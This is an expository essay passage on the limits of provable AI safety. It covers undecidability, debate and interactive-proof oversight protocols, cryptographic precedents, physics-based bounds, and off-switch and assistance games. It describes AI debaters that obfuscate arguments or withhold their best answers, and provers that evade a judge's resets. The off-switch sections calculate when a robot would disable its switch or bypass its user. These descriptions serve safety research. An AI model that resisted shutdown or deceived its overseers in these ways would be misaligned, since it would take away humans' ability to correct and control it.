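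They anticipate part of this reply. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligent machine would use a language that can express any algorithm and would take the state of the world as its input. But seL4 is written in C, which can also express any algorithm. Their better argument assumes that the machine can simulate any other program. Its input could then contain any program, which makes the question undecidable even for a single fixed machine. Yet seL4 also runs whatever program it receives, and its access-control proof does not depend on predicting what that program will do.

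Alfonseca and colleagues use the "busy beaver" problem to show how hard prediction is in practice. The problem is to find the longest time a very simple machine with a given number of internal states can run before it stops. In 2021 they reported that about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. An online collaboration settled the last of them in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, and the longest-running five-state machine that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. So people can solve individual cases of an undecidable problem. But the behaviour of some six-state machines depends on questions like the unsolved Collatz problem in number theory, which nobody knows how to settle, so even a tiny program can be beyond current mathematics if nobody designed it to be understood.

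### Restricting attention to systems that halt

Melo and colleagues draw a different conclusion from Rice's theorem. They want developers to build AI systems from parts with proven properties, and above all to guarantee that the system always stops. An ordinary neural network always stops because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input has L bits, the safety question is decidable, because someone could in principle check the output for each of the 2ᴸ possible inputs. For black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, that means 2⁷⁸⁴ inputs, a number with 237 digits.

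Melo and colleagues therefore propose a filter in which a "judge function" examines each output and the system replaces any rejected output with a harmless default. This guarantees that every output passes the judge function, but someone still has to write a judge function that recognises harm, a problem they set aside.

A language model stops if its developers cap the length of its answers, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly might never stop. Melo and colleagues suggest either a global step counter or a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers) with a time penalty that eventually outweighs any reward. The counter guarantees that the agent stops. The penalty only gives it a reason to stop, and only if the agent maximises that function. The second method therefore assumes a solution to the problem they began with, which is whether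 a trained system pursues the objective it was given. They acknowledge that a system that halts may still be misaligned. An agent can also do a lot of harm before the counter runs out.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that finiteness isn't enough to make alignment verifiable. He relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure. He concedes that a single fixed finite system is decidable, but argues that a self-improving system could turn into any of infinitely many others. He also applies Rice's theorem to the property of remaining safe after the next self-modification and concludes that a lasting safety certificate is possible only once a system's behaviour has stopped changing.

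The water tank controller is a counterexample to this last claim. Suppose it rewrites itself every night to shut the valve at a new level between 90 and 95 litres. Its behaviour may never settle, but one short proof covers every version. More generally, a system could refuse every modification without a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita would call this a sacrifice of generality, and he is right that the system would miss some safe improvements. The theorem doesn't establish how large this sacrifice would be in practice.

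### Truthfulness and complexity

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can have all three of the properties in their title. The result depends heavily on their definitions:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

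In the simplest case, a system A checks whether programs always stop. A program G runs A on G's own code. If A answers that G always stops, G loops forever, and otherwise G stops at once. A positive answer would be false, so a safe A never gives one, and therefore G stops. People who trust A can conclude from this reasoning that G stops, but A can't output that answer.

"Safe" here means truthful, and the failure is a refusal to answer a question about a program built around A, which does no obvious harm. People can have the same problem. If someone asks Anna "Will you answer no to this question?", she can't truthfully answer yes or no, but a bystander who sees her stay silent knows the answer is no. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general, and they accept that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They prove a similar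 result for systems that give probabilities, where each probability need only be within 0.25 of the truth.

Their result for limited running times matters more in practice. For any number of steps T, they construct a program that does not finish within T steps, but a safe system can't confirm this without running for almost T steps, even though people who trust the system have a short proof of it. So putting a time limit on programs, as Melo and colleagues recommend, makes questions about them answerable but doesn't always make the answers quick to find.

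Another recent limit uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) encodes an AI system's input, its output and a safety policy as one string x. If a fixed formal system proves only true statements and a computer can list its proofs, then once n is large enough, the system can't prove "x complies with the policy and has complexity above n" for any x.

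Suppose a formal system could prove, for some specific string x, that any program that prints x must be more than n bits long, with n equal to a million. A program could list all the system's proofs until it found one of such a statement, and then print the x in it. This program would contain only the search procedure, the rules of the formal system and the number n, which takes about 20 bits to write down. If the rules are reasonably short, the whole program is far shorter than a million bits, yet it prints a string that supposedly needs more than a million.

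Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. That doesn't follow, because his theorem is about proving compliance and complexity together. For example, a policy might forbid a car from exceeding 50 km/h. The input may be hours of camera footage with enormous complexity, but the verifier only has to compare the car's speed with 50 km/h. Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output instead of relying on a universal verifier, but if his conclusion were true, some of those proofs wouldn't exist either.

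### How a weak judge can check a strong prover

Suppose a colour-blind judge holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a prover claims that their colours differ. The judge puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the prover could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers in a row, the judge can therefore be almost certain that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference.

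In an interactive proof, an honest prover can convince a judge of a true claim, while a dishonest one almost never gets a false claim accepted. Around 1990, theorists showed that a single prover can convince a fast judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, however long the computation takes. PSPACE almost certainly contains problems far beyond what the judge could solve alone.

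The proof of that theorem needs access to every step of the computation, so it fails when some steps consult a black box, such as a human opinion or an external database. Complexity theorists call the black box an oracle, and say that a result "relativizes" if it holds for every oracle. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) quotes the UK AISI team's view that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

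Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between two provers in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. For example, in a board game that lasts 30 moves, with 30 options at each move, one debater might claim that White can force a win while the other denies it. Checking every possible game would mean checking 30³⁰, or about 2 × 10⁴⁴. Instead, the first debater plays White, the second plays Black, and the judge looks only at who won. If White can force a win, the first debater can win whatever Black plays. If not, the second debater can refute the claim by preventing White from winning.

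Every problem in PSPACE can be turned into a debate like this of manageable length. Conversely, a computer can find the winner of any such debate by exploring one line of play at a time, which takes little memory but a lot of time. So debate lets the judge decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate between two AIs might go after the first writes a large change to some software. The second AI claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, the second disputes what a library call does, and eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed. A person can check that without understanding the rest of the code.

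### Obfuscated arguments

The PSPACE result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one always finds the right reply. Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest one can split an easy question into, say, a thousand hard subclaims, one of them false. Both debaters may know that there is a flaw, but neither can find it. If the honest debater challenges a subclaim at random, she loses 999 times out of 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this problem arose unplanned in earlier experiments on debate.

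An earlier solution was to make the debater write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge, which gives up much of the efficiency of debate. In the new protocol, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. Alice must then choose one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she has hidden a flaw that neither of them can find, Bob can assign low probabilities, and Alice can't reliably show that any of them is wrong. Bob therefore wins on average, with computing effort comparable to Alice's.

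The protocol disadvantages honest arguments that are "unstable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion needs a hundred independent subclaims to be true. If Bob gives each of them a probability of 99% instead of 100%, the probability of the conclusion drops to about 37%. Long deductive arguments often have this form, so the protocol seems better suited to claims supported by several independent pieces of evidence. But UK AISI warns that evidence supplied by an AI may look independent while coming from a single source. It also warns that a debater may deliberately withhold its best answers so that training never reinforces them.

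When an argument is unstable, the protocol tends to reject it, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. But stability was hard to define correctly. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the definition in an earlier preprint caused an error in its main theorem, so a safety case based on that preprint would have relied on a faulty proof. Three researchers found and fixed the error and are now co-authors.

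### Rewinding the prover

Debate still assumes that one of the two provers is truthful. Guan and colleagues (October 2026) remove this assumption for some computations by using the judge's control over the computer that runs the prover. The judge can save a snapshot of the prover and restore it later, so the prover has no memory of what happened in between.

The prover first works out a full record of the computation, including every answer it claims the oracle would give. The record is too long for the judge to read in full, so the judge asks about a few places in it. A dishonest prover could normally adapt each answer to the earlier questions, but the judge restores the snapshot before every question, so the prover can do no better than if it had fixed the whole record in advance.

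The method works only for robust computations, whose final answer stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the oracle is a person and the result can change only if more than 10% of her judgements change. A false result then requires a record in which more than 10% of the judgements are false. If the judge checks 44 judgements from the record at random, the chance of missing every false one is below 1%, however long the record is.

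Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with a small image classifier as the oracle. The largest computation made about 67 million calls to the classifier, while the judge typically needed only about 76, with roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. The judge was faster than direct computation only when the computation made at least about seven million calls, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time. If each call were a question to a human expert, the saving in calls would matter far more than the saving in running time.

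Robustness is a demanding condition for safety because whether a program contains a malicious line can depend on one judgement in a million, and the method gives no guarantee in that case. The guarantee also fails if the prover can keep notes in storage that the judge doesn't reset, which is a serious restriction for an agent with internet access.

### What "provable security" leaves out

Wei Dai, the computer engineer who proposed the early digital currency b-money, recommended that safety researchers study cryptography because its work on "provable security" is the nearest precedent for provable safety. In both cases, the proof has to hold against an intelligent opponent who looks for what the designer overlooked. Luke Muehlhauser examined this precedent in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, starting with an encryption scheme that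 Michael Rabin published in 1979.

Rabin's scheme turns a message into a number, squares it and keeps the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two secret prime numbers. Decryption means finding a square root. Rabin proved that anyone who can do this without the primes can also find the primes. For example, suppose n = 77 and you choose 10. Its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23. You then ask a codebreaker for a number whose square leaves 23. The four possible answers are 10, 32, 45 and 67. The codebreaker doesn't know which one you started from, so half the time the answer will be 32 or 45. Either one reveals a prime factor of 77, because 32 − 10 = 22 shares the factor 11 with 77, and 45 − 10 = 35 shares the factor 7.

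So breaking the scheme is at least as hard as factoring n. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so the theorem is conditional on an assumption about complexity, as are most security proofs. These assumptions may be less secure than they looked. Guan and colleagues mention recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. If they are correct, a further result gives a faster attack on the elliptic-curve problem behind much everyday encryption.

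Ron Rivest soon found a second gap in Rabin's scheme. An attacker might trick the legitimate user into decrypting numbers of the attacker's choice. Rabin's proof shows how to find the primes using anyone who can break the code, and the attacker can use the user's decryptions in the same way. Rabin's theorem was still true, but it didn't cover an opponent who could ask for decryptions. Muehlhauser also describes how Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked a version of the RSA encryption system in 1998 using the error messages it returned, and how other attackers have measured a computer's power consumption or radiation. In terms of a safety proof, these attacks exploit false or missing premises about what the opponent can do and observe.

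The proof itself can also be wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a security proof. Two years later Hwang and colleagues broke the scheme. Its four-page proof contained a mistake that nobody had caught.

Muehlhauser concluded that proofs increase confidence without guaranteeing safety. He went further in a slogan for Friendly AI, "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." Cryptography doesn't support this claim. AES, the standard cipher for most encrypted data, has no proof that reduces its security to a well-known hard problem, yet it has survived more than two decades of attacks. But inspecting a finished system also has limits, since some planted flaws may be computationally undetectable.

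After attacks like Rivest's, cryptographers changed their standard definitions to allow for an opponent who can request decryptions. Schemes that meet these definitions resist a whole class of attacks that earlier proofs did not cover. But cryptographers learned which definitions were too weak only through public failures, and the damage each time was a broken code. Someone who writes the first specification for a superintelligent agent may not get a chance to revise it after a failure.

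## Does a safety proof need physics?

An AI agent, like the computers whose power consumption gave away their secrets, is a physical machine. It also acts in a physical world, so some researchers want physics in the proof. They have made three separate claims:

- The agent's goals must be defined in physical terms, or they may stop making sense as the agent learns more.
- A proof about harm needs a model of the physical world.
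- The laws of physics can limit what a hostile agent is able to do.

The claim about models has the best support, but most of what it calls for is engineering measurement, not fundamental physics. (Physicists also study the statistics of neural networks, which bears on learning theory.)

### Goals and particles

An agent with almost any goal has reason to keep that goal and to improve its model of the world. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014) argues that these two aims can conflict, because a better model may reveal that the goal refers to nothing. For example, an AI told to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven might start by encouraging compassion and churchgoing, then learn enough about the brain to conclude that there are no souls. The goal "maximise the meaningfulness of human life" might fail in the same way.

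Tegmark infers that only goals stated in physical quantities are guaranteed to stay well defined, and he can't find one that anybody would want. Maximising entropy leads to a uniform, unchanging universe. Maximising the amount of consciousness could favour 10 billion people in unbearable pain over 9 billion happy ones. Humans are not the best solution to any known physics problem, so an agent with such a goal could probably achieve it better by eliminating them.

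This argument is about an agent with one final goal for the whole future of the universe. Such a goal would have to rank more than a googolplex of particle arrangements, most of them without stars or people. A safety specification can cover far less. The water tank's limit of 100 litres is already a physical quantity, and discoveries about the nature of water are unlikely to make it meaningless. Physical terms also don't always help. One of Tegmark's candidates is the share of all matter that takes the form of human beings, but someone would have to decide which arrangements of particles count as human.

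Tegmark also worries that an agent which understands where its goal came from may subvert it, as people use contraception to defeat the "goal" of their genes. The comparison works if training gives the agent only rough substitutes for the intended goal, since evolution gave people a desire for sex, not for as many descendants as possible. It is much weaker for an agent that has the intended goal, because the same reasoning gives that agent grounds to protect it.

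### The diamond problem

An agent's ontology is the set of objects and states in its model of the world, and its utility function usually refers to them. De Blanc (2011) pointed out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that when an agent replaces its ontology, its utility function may no longer apply to anything. His example is an agent that must keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms, and that then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are no longer basic objects.

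Soares illustrates the problem with an agent that values only diamond, defined as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. Later the agent learns nuclear physics, where the basic objects are protons and neutrons. Its built-in carbon detector finds nothing in the new model, and the agent may start searching for hidden "true carbon". A chemist would read "carbon" as "atom with six protons". It is hard to make an agent reinterpret its concepts this way reliably for theories that nobody has thought of yet. It is harder still if the agent's model can be any computer program, since nothing in the program need be labelled as an atom.

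De Blanc's partial solution for small models translates each state of the new model into a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The agent rates the new state by the average utility of those old states, weighted by probability. If the agent translates a state into the old model, takes an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold in the other direction. A computer search looks for the translation with the smallest total error.

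In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five squares. The best translation from ten runs of the search matches the ends to the ends and splits the new middle square about equally between the two old inner squares. The right end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect. But if the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the new second square would get 1 and the middle square about 0.5, and the mathematics can't show whether the designer would have wanted the middle square to have that value.

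De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. He also considers defining utility by the agent's sensor readings, which mean the same thing under any theory. He rejects this because the agent might then manipulate the readings instead of changing the world.

New physics can cause an ontological crisis, but knowing the right physics doesn't resolve it, because someone still has to work out which new objects the old terms refer to. Guaranteed safe AI avoids part of the problem because its specification refers to the verifier's world model, which can stay fixed while the agent's beliefs change. But the verifier's model may then leave out things the agent has learned.

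### The car on a wet road

Even a well-defined specification gives little protection if the world model is wrong. Control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, provides a simple example.

A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its braking rate, so it needs 400/16 = 25 m. Its developer proves that it never hits a stationary obstacle if it starts braking at least 25 m away. On a wet road it can brake at only 4 m/s² and needs 50 m to stop. If it starts braking 25 m from a parked lorry, it hits the lorry at about 14 m/s. The proof is still correct, as with the tank's faulty sensor.

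To cover all speeds and distances at once, engineers look for a safe set, a collection of states that the system can always stay inside. "Not touching the lorry" does not define such a set, because a car 1 m away at 20 m/s is not touching the lorry yet but can no longer avoid it. The safe set has to exclude these doomed states. For the car, it contains every state in which the distance to the lorry, d, is at least the stopping distance. A barrier function expresses this as a single number:

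h = d − v²/(2a)

The car is in the safe set as long as h is at least 0. Under full braking, d falls at rate v. The speed falls at rate a, so v²/(2a) also falls at rate v. The two changes cancel, and h stays constant. A controller that brakes fully whenever h reaches 0 therefore keeps h from becoming negative. Since v²/(2a) can't be negative, d can't be either, so the car never goes past the lorry's bumper.

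This is the same reasoning as the loop invariant in the division program, applied to continuous motion. Practical controllers usually follow a gentler rule that lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches 0, so the car does not brake hard at the last moment. They also need a margin, because if the controller checks the distance ten times a second, the car travels 2 m between checks at this speed.

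On the wet road the controller still calculates h with a = 8, but the car slows at only 4 m/s². So v²/(2a) falls at half the rate of d, and h drops at v/2, or 10 m/s at first. The car leaves the safe set at once. The false premise is the value of a, which engineers get by testing tyres on roads, not by deriving it from particle physics.

Similar methods work on real systems. In 2015 researchers identified the positions in which advice from ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, keeps two planes apart, and they verified the result with a theorem prover. The proof assumes that the planes respond as advised and that nothing on board breaks.

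### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics of provable safety argue that for the harms people fear most from AI, nobody could write the model a proof would need. Their main example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesisers should not run without a proof of safety. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He points out that scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and that the proof would also need quantum chemistry.

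Part of the objection is that chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a computer could derive what a new virus does to a person. The best simulations are very far from predicting that. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium stripped down to about 500 genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and nearly all of them are more complicated than that bacterium.

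Even with complete rules, the computer would also need the system's starting state. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, published in 2024, takes up 1.4 petabytes and covers about a millionth of the brain. In chaotic systems, small errors in the measured starting state grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, forecasting ten days further ahead requires measurements about a thousand times as precise.

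Critics also ask how a buyer could know that the synthesiser on the bench is the one described in the proof. Someone would have to inspect it for faulty parts and hidden changes, so the buyer can't rely on the proof alone.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more basic worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thinks a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. For ordinary machines this risk seems minor. Relativity changed the car's calculated stopping distance by a few parts in a million billion, while rain doubles the actual distance. Engineers have good fundamental laws for ordinary matter, but they can't calculate from those laws what a cell or a crowd will do.

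The simplified models that engineers use instead can fail without any new physics. In 2014 researchers showed that a program can flip bits in a memory chip by repeatedly reading nearby rows of cells, which disturbs the charge in adjacent rows. Such an attack, known as Rowhammer, can change memory that the attacker has no permission to write to. The access-control proof for seL4 does not rule it out, because the proof assumes that memory keeps whatever the processor stored there.

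### Proving less

One answer from supporters of proof is to make the world model cautious, like the water tank's "at most 5 litres". For the car, the developer can calculate h with a lower limit on the braking rate, say 4 m/s², instead of the exact rate. If the car brakes harder than that, the stopping distance in the formula shrinks faster than the car approaches the lorry, so h rises. One proof then covers the whole range from dry to wet roads without an accurate model of any of them. Engineers call this conservative over-approximation. It also handles inaccurate measurements. If the sensor may overstate the distance by 2 m, the car keeps an extra 2 m.

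This caution makes a system less useful. The cautious car leaves 50 m when 25 m would often be enough, and a car that allowed for braking at only 1 m/s² on ice would leave 200 m. For some questions the method fails altogether. The worst case for an unfamiliar DNA sequence is a pandemic, so a cautious verifier would have to reject every new sequence, including those for vaccines.

For DNA, it is better to prove something narrower than safety for humans. A synthesiser could refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from a biosafety authority, or any that contains a long stretch of a listed pathogen's sequence. Software can check either rule without simulating a body, because a DNA sequence is a string of four letters. The critics' figures about cells and brains don't count against this narrower claim, though they do count against the stronger one that Tegmark and Omohundro suggested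 by writing that design software should make only what is "provably safe for humans".

In the narrower claim, the biology becomes a premise. The machine will make a dangerous sequence if the authority signs it by mistake, and a new pathogen that resembles nothing on the list will get through. Still, people can review and update the list, and they don't need to understand all of microbiology to know that smallpox belongs on it.

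The claim is also now about a machine rather than the world. It fails if someone opens the case and rewires the machine to bypass the check, so Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors for temperature, radiation, acceleration, pressure and other signs of tampering. When a sensor detects an attack, the device would erase its cryptographic keys and perhaps destroy any dangerous material inside. They admit that this gives an attacker an easy way to disable the device.

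Ideally, they want a proof that the device detects every physically possible attack. That is very ambitious, because designers add sensors for attacks that someone has thought of, and for decades nobody designed memory chips with Rowhammer in mind. But a sealed box is much easier to model than a human body, and physicists and electrical engineers know a good deal about how signals get in and out of one.

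### What physical law rules out

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said that harm should be "impossible according to the laws of physics", since no AI can break those laws however intelligent it is. Some physical limits apply to any adversary. For example, conservation of energy means that a robot with a 1 kWh battery and no other source of energy can do at most 3.6 million joules of work, enough to lift a one-tonne car about 370 m. But the robot needs almost none of that energy to press the button that opens a dam, so limiting its own work doesn't limit the harm it can set off.

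Physics sets a similar limit on code-breaking. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A computer that tried all 2²⁵⁶ keys of a strong cipher, and erased a single bit for each, would need about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, which the Sun would take more than 10²² years to supply. But a mathematical shortcut or a stolen key would make the search unnecessary, and a computer that erased fewer bits would use less energy. Physics therefore rules out only one method of attack here, and cryptographers have to rely on unproven assumptions to rule out the others.

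Hardware designed to run only proven code will do so only if the factory made it correctly and nobody has altered it since. Tegmark and Omohundro compare such hardware to a universe that can't contain a perpetual motion machine, which overstates the guarantee, because perpetual motion is impossible whatever anyone builds. Their list of open problems includes how to bound the error in treating a physical device as a computation. Without that bound, nobody can show that a given device makes harm physically impossible.

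The result Tegmark presented in his talk did not involve physics. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted its method as Python code, and proved in Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly. He also proposed a weaker legal standard than physical impossibility. He wanted the law to require quantitative safety bounds for very capable AI, as it does for drugs, and drug companies get their figures from clinical trials.

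### Does it matter what an agent is made of?

Agent foundations research takes nearly the opposite view, and Soares's guide does not list physics among the basic subjects. The reasoning is that an algorithm has the same properties in any material. The division program gives the right quotient on silicon, brass gears or paper. If an agent is dangerous because of what it aims at and how well it plans, a theorem about aims and planning should hold for any hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this principle, called substrate independence, and note that much of computer science depends on it.

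This is a good reason to leave physics out of the definitions, but not out of a safety case for a particular agent. A safety case assumes that the machine carries out its algorithm, which is a physical premise that Rowhammer makes false. Soares insists that an agent is part of the world it reasons about, but he represents that world as a computer program and the agent as one of its functions. This model leaves out physical failures such as overheating or a cut wire. An engineer certifying a machine has to account for such failures, although researchers who are still looking for definitions can postpone them.

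### Two recent proposals

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) argues that AI needs physical limits because software alone can't make it safe. The three-page paper reports, as ongoing work, a proof that even simple forms of an AI system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems can be checked quickly, but no known method finds them quickly in every case. Young also argues from information theory that any specification of "harm" must be incomplete, and proposes physical safety bounds that hold whatever state the software is in.

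NP-completeness is weaker evidence than it sounds because it concerns the hardest cases, and engineers routinely solve large NP-complete problems when they check chip designs. The argument about harm is more persuasive, but it applies to hardware too. A fuse that blows at 10 amps limits a 230-volt machine to roughly 2.3 kilowatts regardless of its software, which is the sort of independence Young wants. This works because the designer specified a limit on current, which is easy to define. Someone still has to show that the limit prevents the harm in question, since a chatbot can send a damaging message using very little power.

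*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) makes much broader claims. It extends Landauer's principle from heat to other conserved quantities, and defines intelligence as the amount of goal-directed work an agent does per unit of information it irreversibly processes. The definition is meant to apply equally to brains, chips and quantum systems. The paper also explores a hypothesis about the origin of gravity, which a theory of safe agents would not need. For AI safety, it proposes strict limits on irreversible information flow and entropy production.

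Under Fagan's definition, work equals intelligence multiplied by the information processed, so a cap on information limits an agent's effects only if its intelligence also has a known limit. The cap is loosest for the most capable agents, because an agent that achieves a thousand times as much per unit of information can have a thousand times the effect under the same cap. Fagan mentions that flipping a single bit can trigger a large automated action, and a cap low enough to prevent that would stop the agent from doing anything.

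## Which fields can say what the agent should do?

The water tank's specification requires only that the level never exceed 100 litres. A controller that never opens the valve provably meets it, but leaves the owner without water. Adding "the tank must reach 50 litres within an hour" fixes the specification, but the reason for adding it comes from the owner and could not have come from the proof.

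A proof connects exact statements, and what people want from an agent is not an exact statement until someone writes it down. A proof therefore can't show that the written specification captures what people want. At best, it can show that the specification follows from another, which then needs its own justification. It is always an assumption that the specification matches what people want.

Several fields may help specify what the agent should do. Economists study how to get useful behaviour from an agent with incomplete instructions, and social choice theorists study how to combine the wishes of many people. Psychologists and neuroscientists study how people come to want things. Moral philosophers ask which of those wants an agent ought to serve.

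### The off-switch game

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants to avoid writing a complete specification. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, so a machine should stay uncertain about them. He calls this alternative "provably beneficial" AI. *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017) describes a human who knows what is valuable and a robot that tries to maximise it without knowing what it is. Researchers call this an assistance game.

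*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known example. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to the action being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance to it being worth −10.

- Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 on average.
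- Switching itself off yields 0.
- Waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because a human who knows what she wants allows the good action and stops the bad one.

So the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone, although nobody programmed it to obey. This reason holds only if the human's decision is linked to the action's value. If lightning hit the switch half the time, waiting would yield only 1, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

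Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability q. Waiting yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − q) + 0.4 × (−10) × q = 6 − 10q

The value of waiting falls to 2, the same as acting, when q reaches 0.4. Above that, the robot serves the human better, by its own estimate, if it disables the switch and acts. A more confident robot stops waiting at a lower error rate. If it gives the good outcome a 95% chance, acting yields 9 and waiting yields 9.5 − 10q, so acting is better once q exceeds 0.05. In this example, the robot defers only as long as the human errs less often than the robot's own best guess would.

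That is sensible in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. It is dangerous when the robot's confidence is misplaced. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then fails to choose useful actions. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

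A fixed q is also a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake, and give the probability that the human allows an action of value U as

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 10, she wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 27% of the time and an action worth 1 about 48% of the time.

Russell's approach removes the need to write down what people want, but it adds premises about how well they judge. Someone has to measure their error rate, q, which probably varies with the person, the question and the time of day, and the robot has to estimate it correctly. If q is 0.1 but the robot estimates it as 0.5, the robot disables the switch, even though the theorem still holds. An agent that has been proved corrigible (that is, proved to accept correction or shutdown by its operators) can therefore still resist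 shutdown if the proof's assumptions about human psychology are wrong.

### When the agent knows more than the human

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an AI assistant helps a user delete files. Only the user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. Only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained suits the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

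| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user must decide based only on her version. On 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On 2.0, it is worth +2, so she agrees, and the overall average is 1. If the assistant instead runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the best joint plan has the assistant bypass the user half the time, even though she reasons perfectly and they want the same thing.

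The assistant could avoid this problem by telling her which code it has. Garber and colleagues confirm that an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed can always leave the decision to the human. But they prove that letting the assistant communicate a limited amount sometimes makes it defer less, as does giving the human more information. This matters for a superintelligent agent, which could rarely put all it knows into a form a person could absorb. A designer can still require the assistant to ask every time and accept an average of 1 instead of 1.75. The designer has to impose this rule because the assistant's wish to help doesn't produce it.

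### Guarantees over many rounds

Real assistants interact with people repeatedly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this case. The human sees the state of the world, but the assistant sees only the human's actions. Over T rounds, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best joint plan would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, the shortfall averages 0.1 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.01 per round over 100 million. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that guaranteeing a larger share than 1 − 1/e is computationally intractable.

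This is one of the few theorems about a helpful agent. But it bounds only the total value across rounds, so a single round can still go very badly. It also assumes that the human, like the assistant, follows a prescribed algorithm, which is a much stronger assumption than that people rarely make errors.

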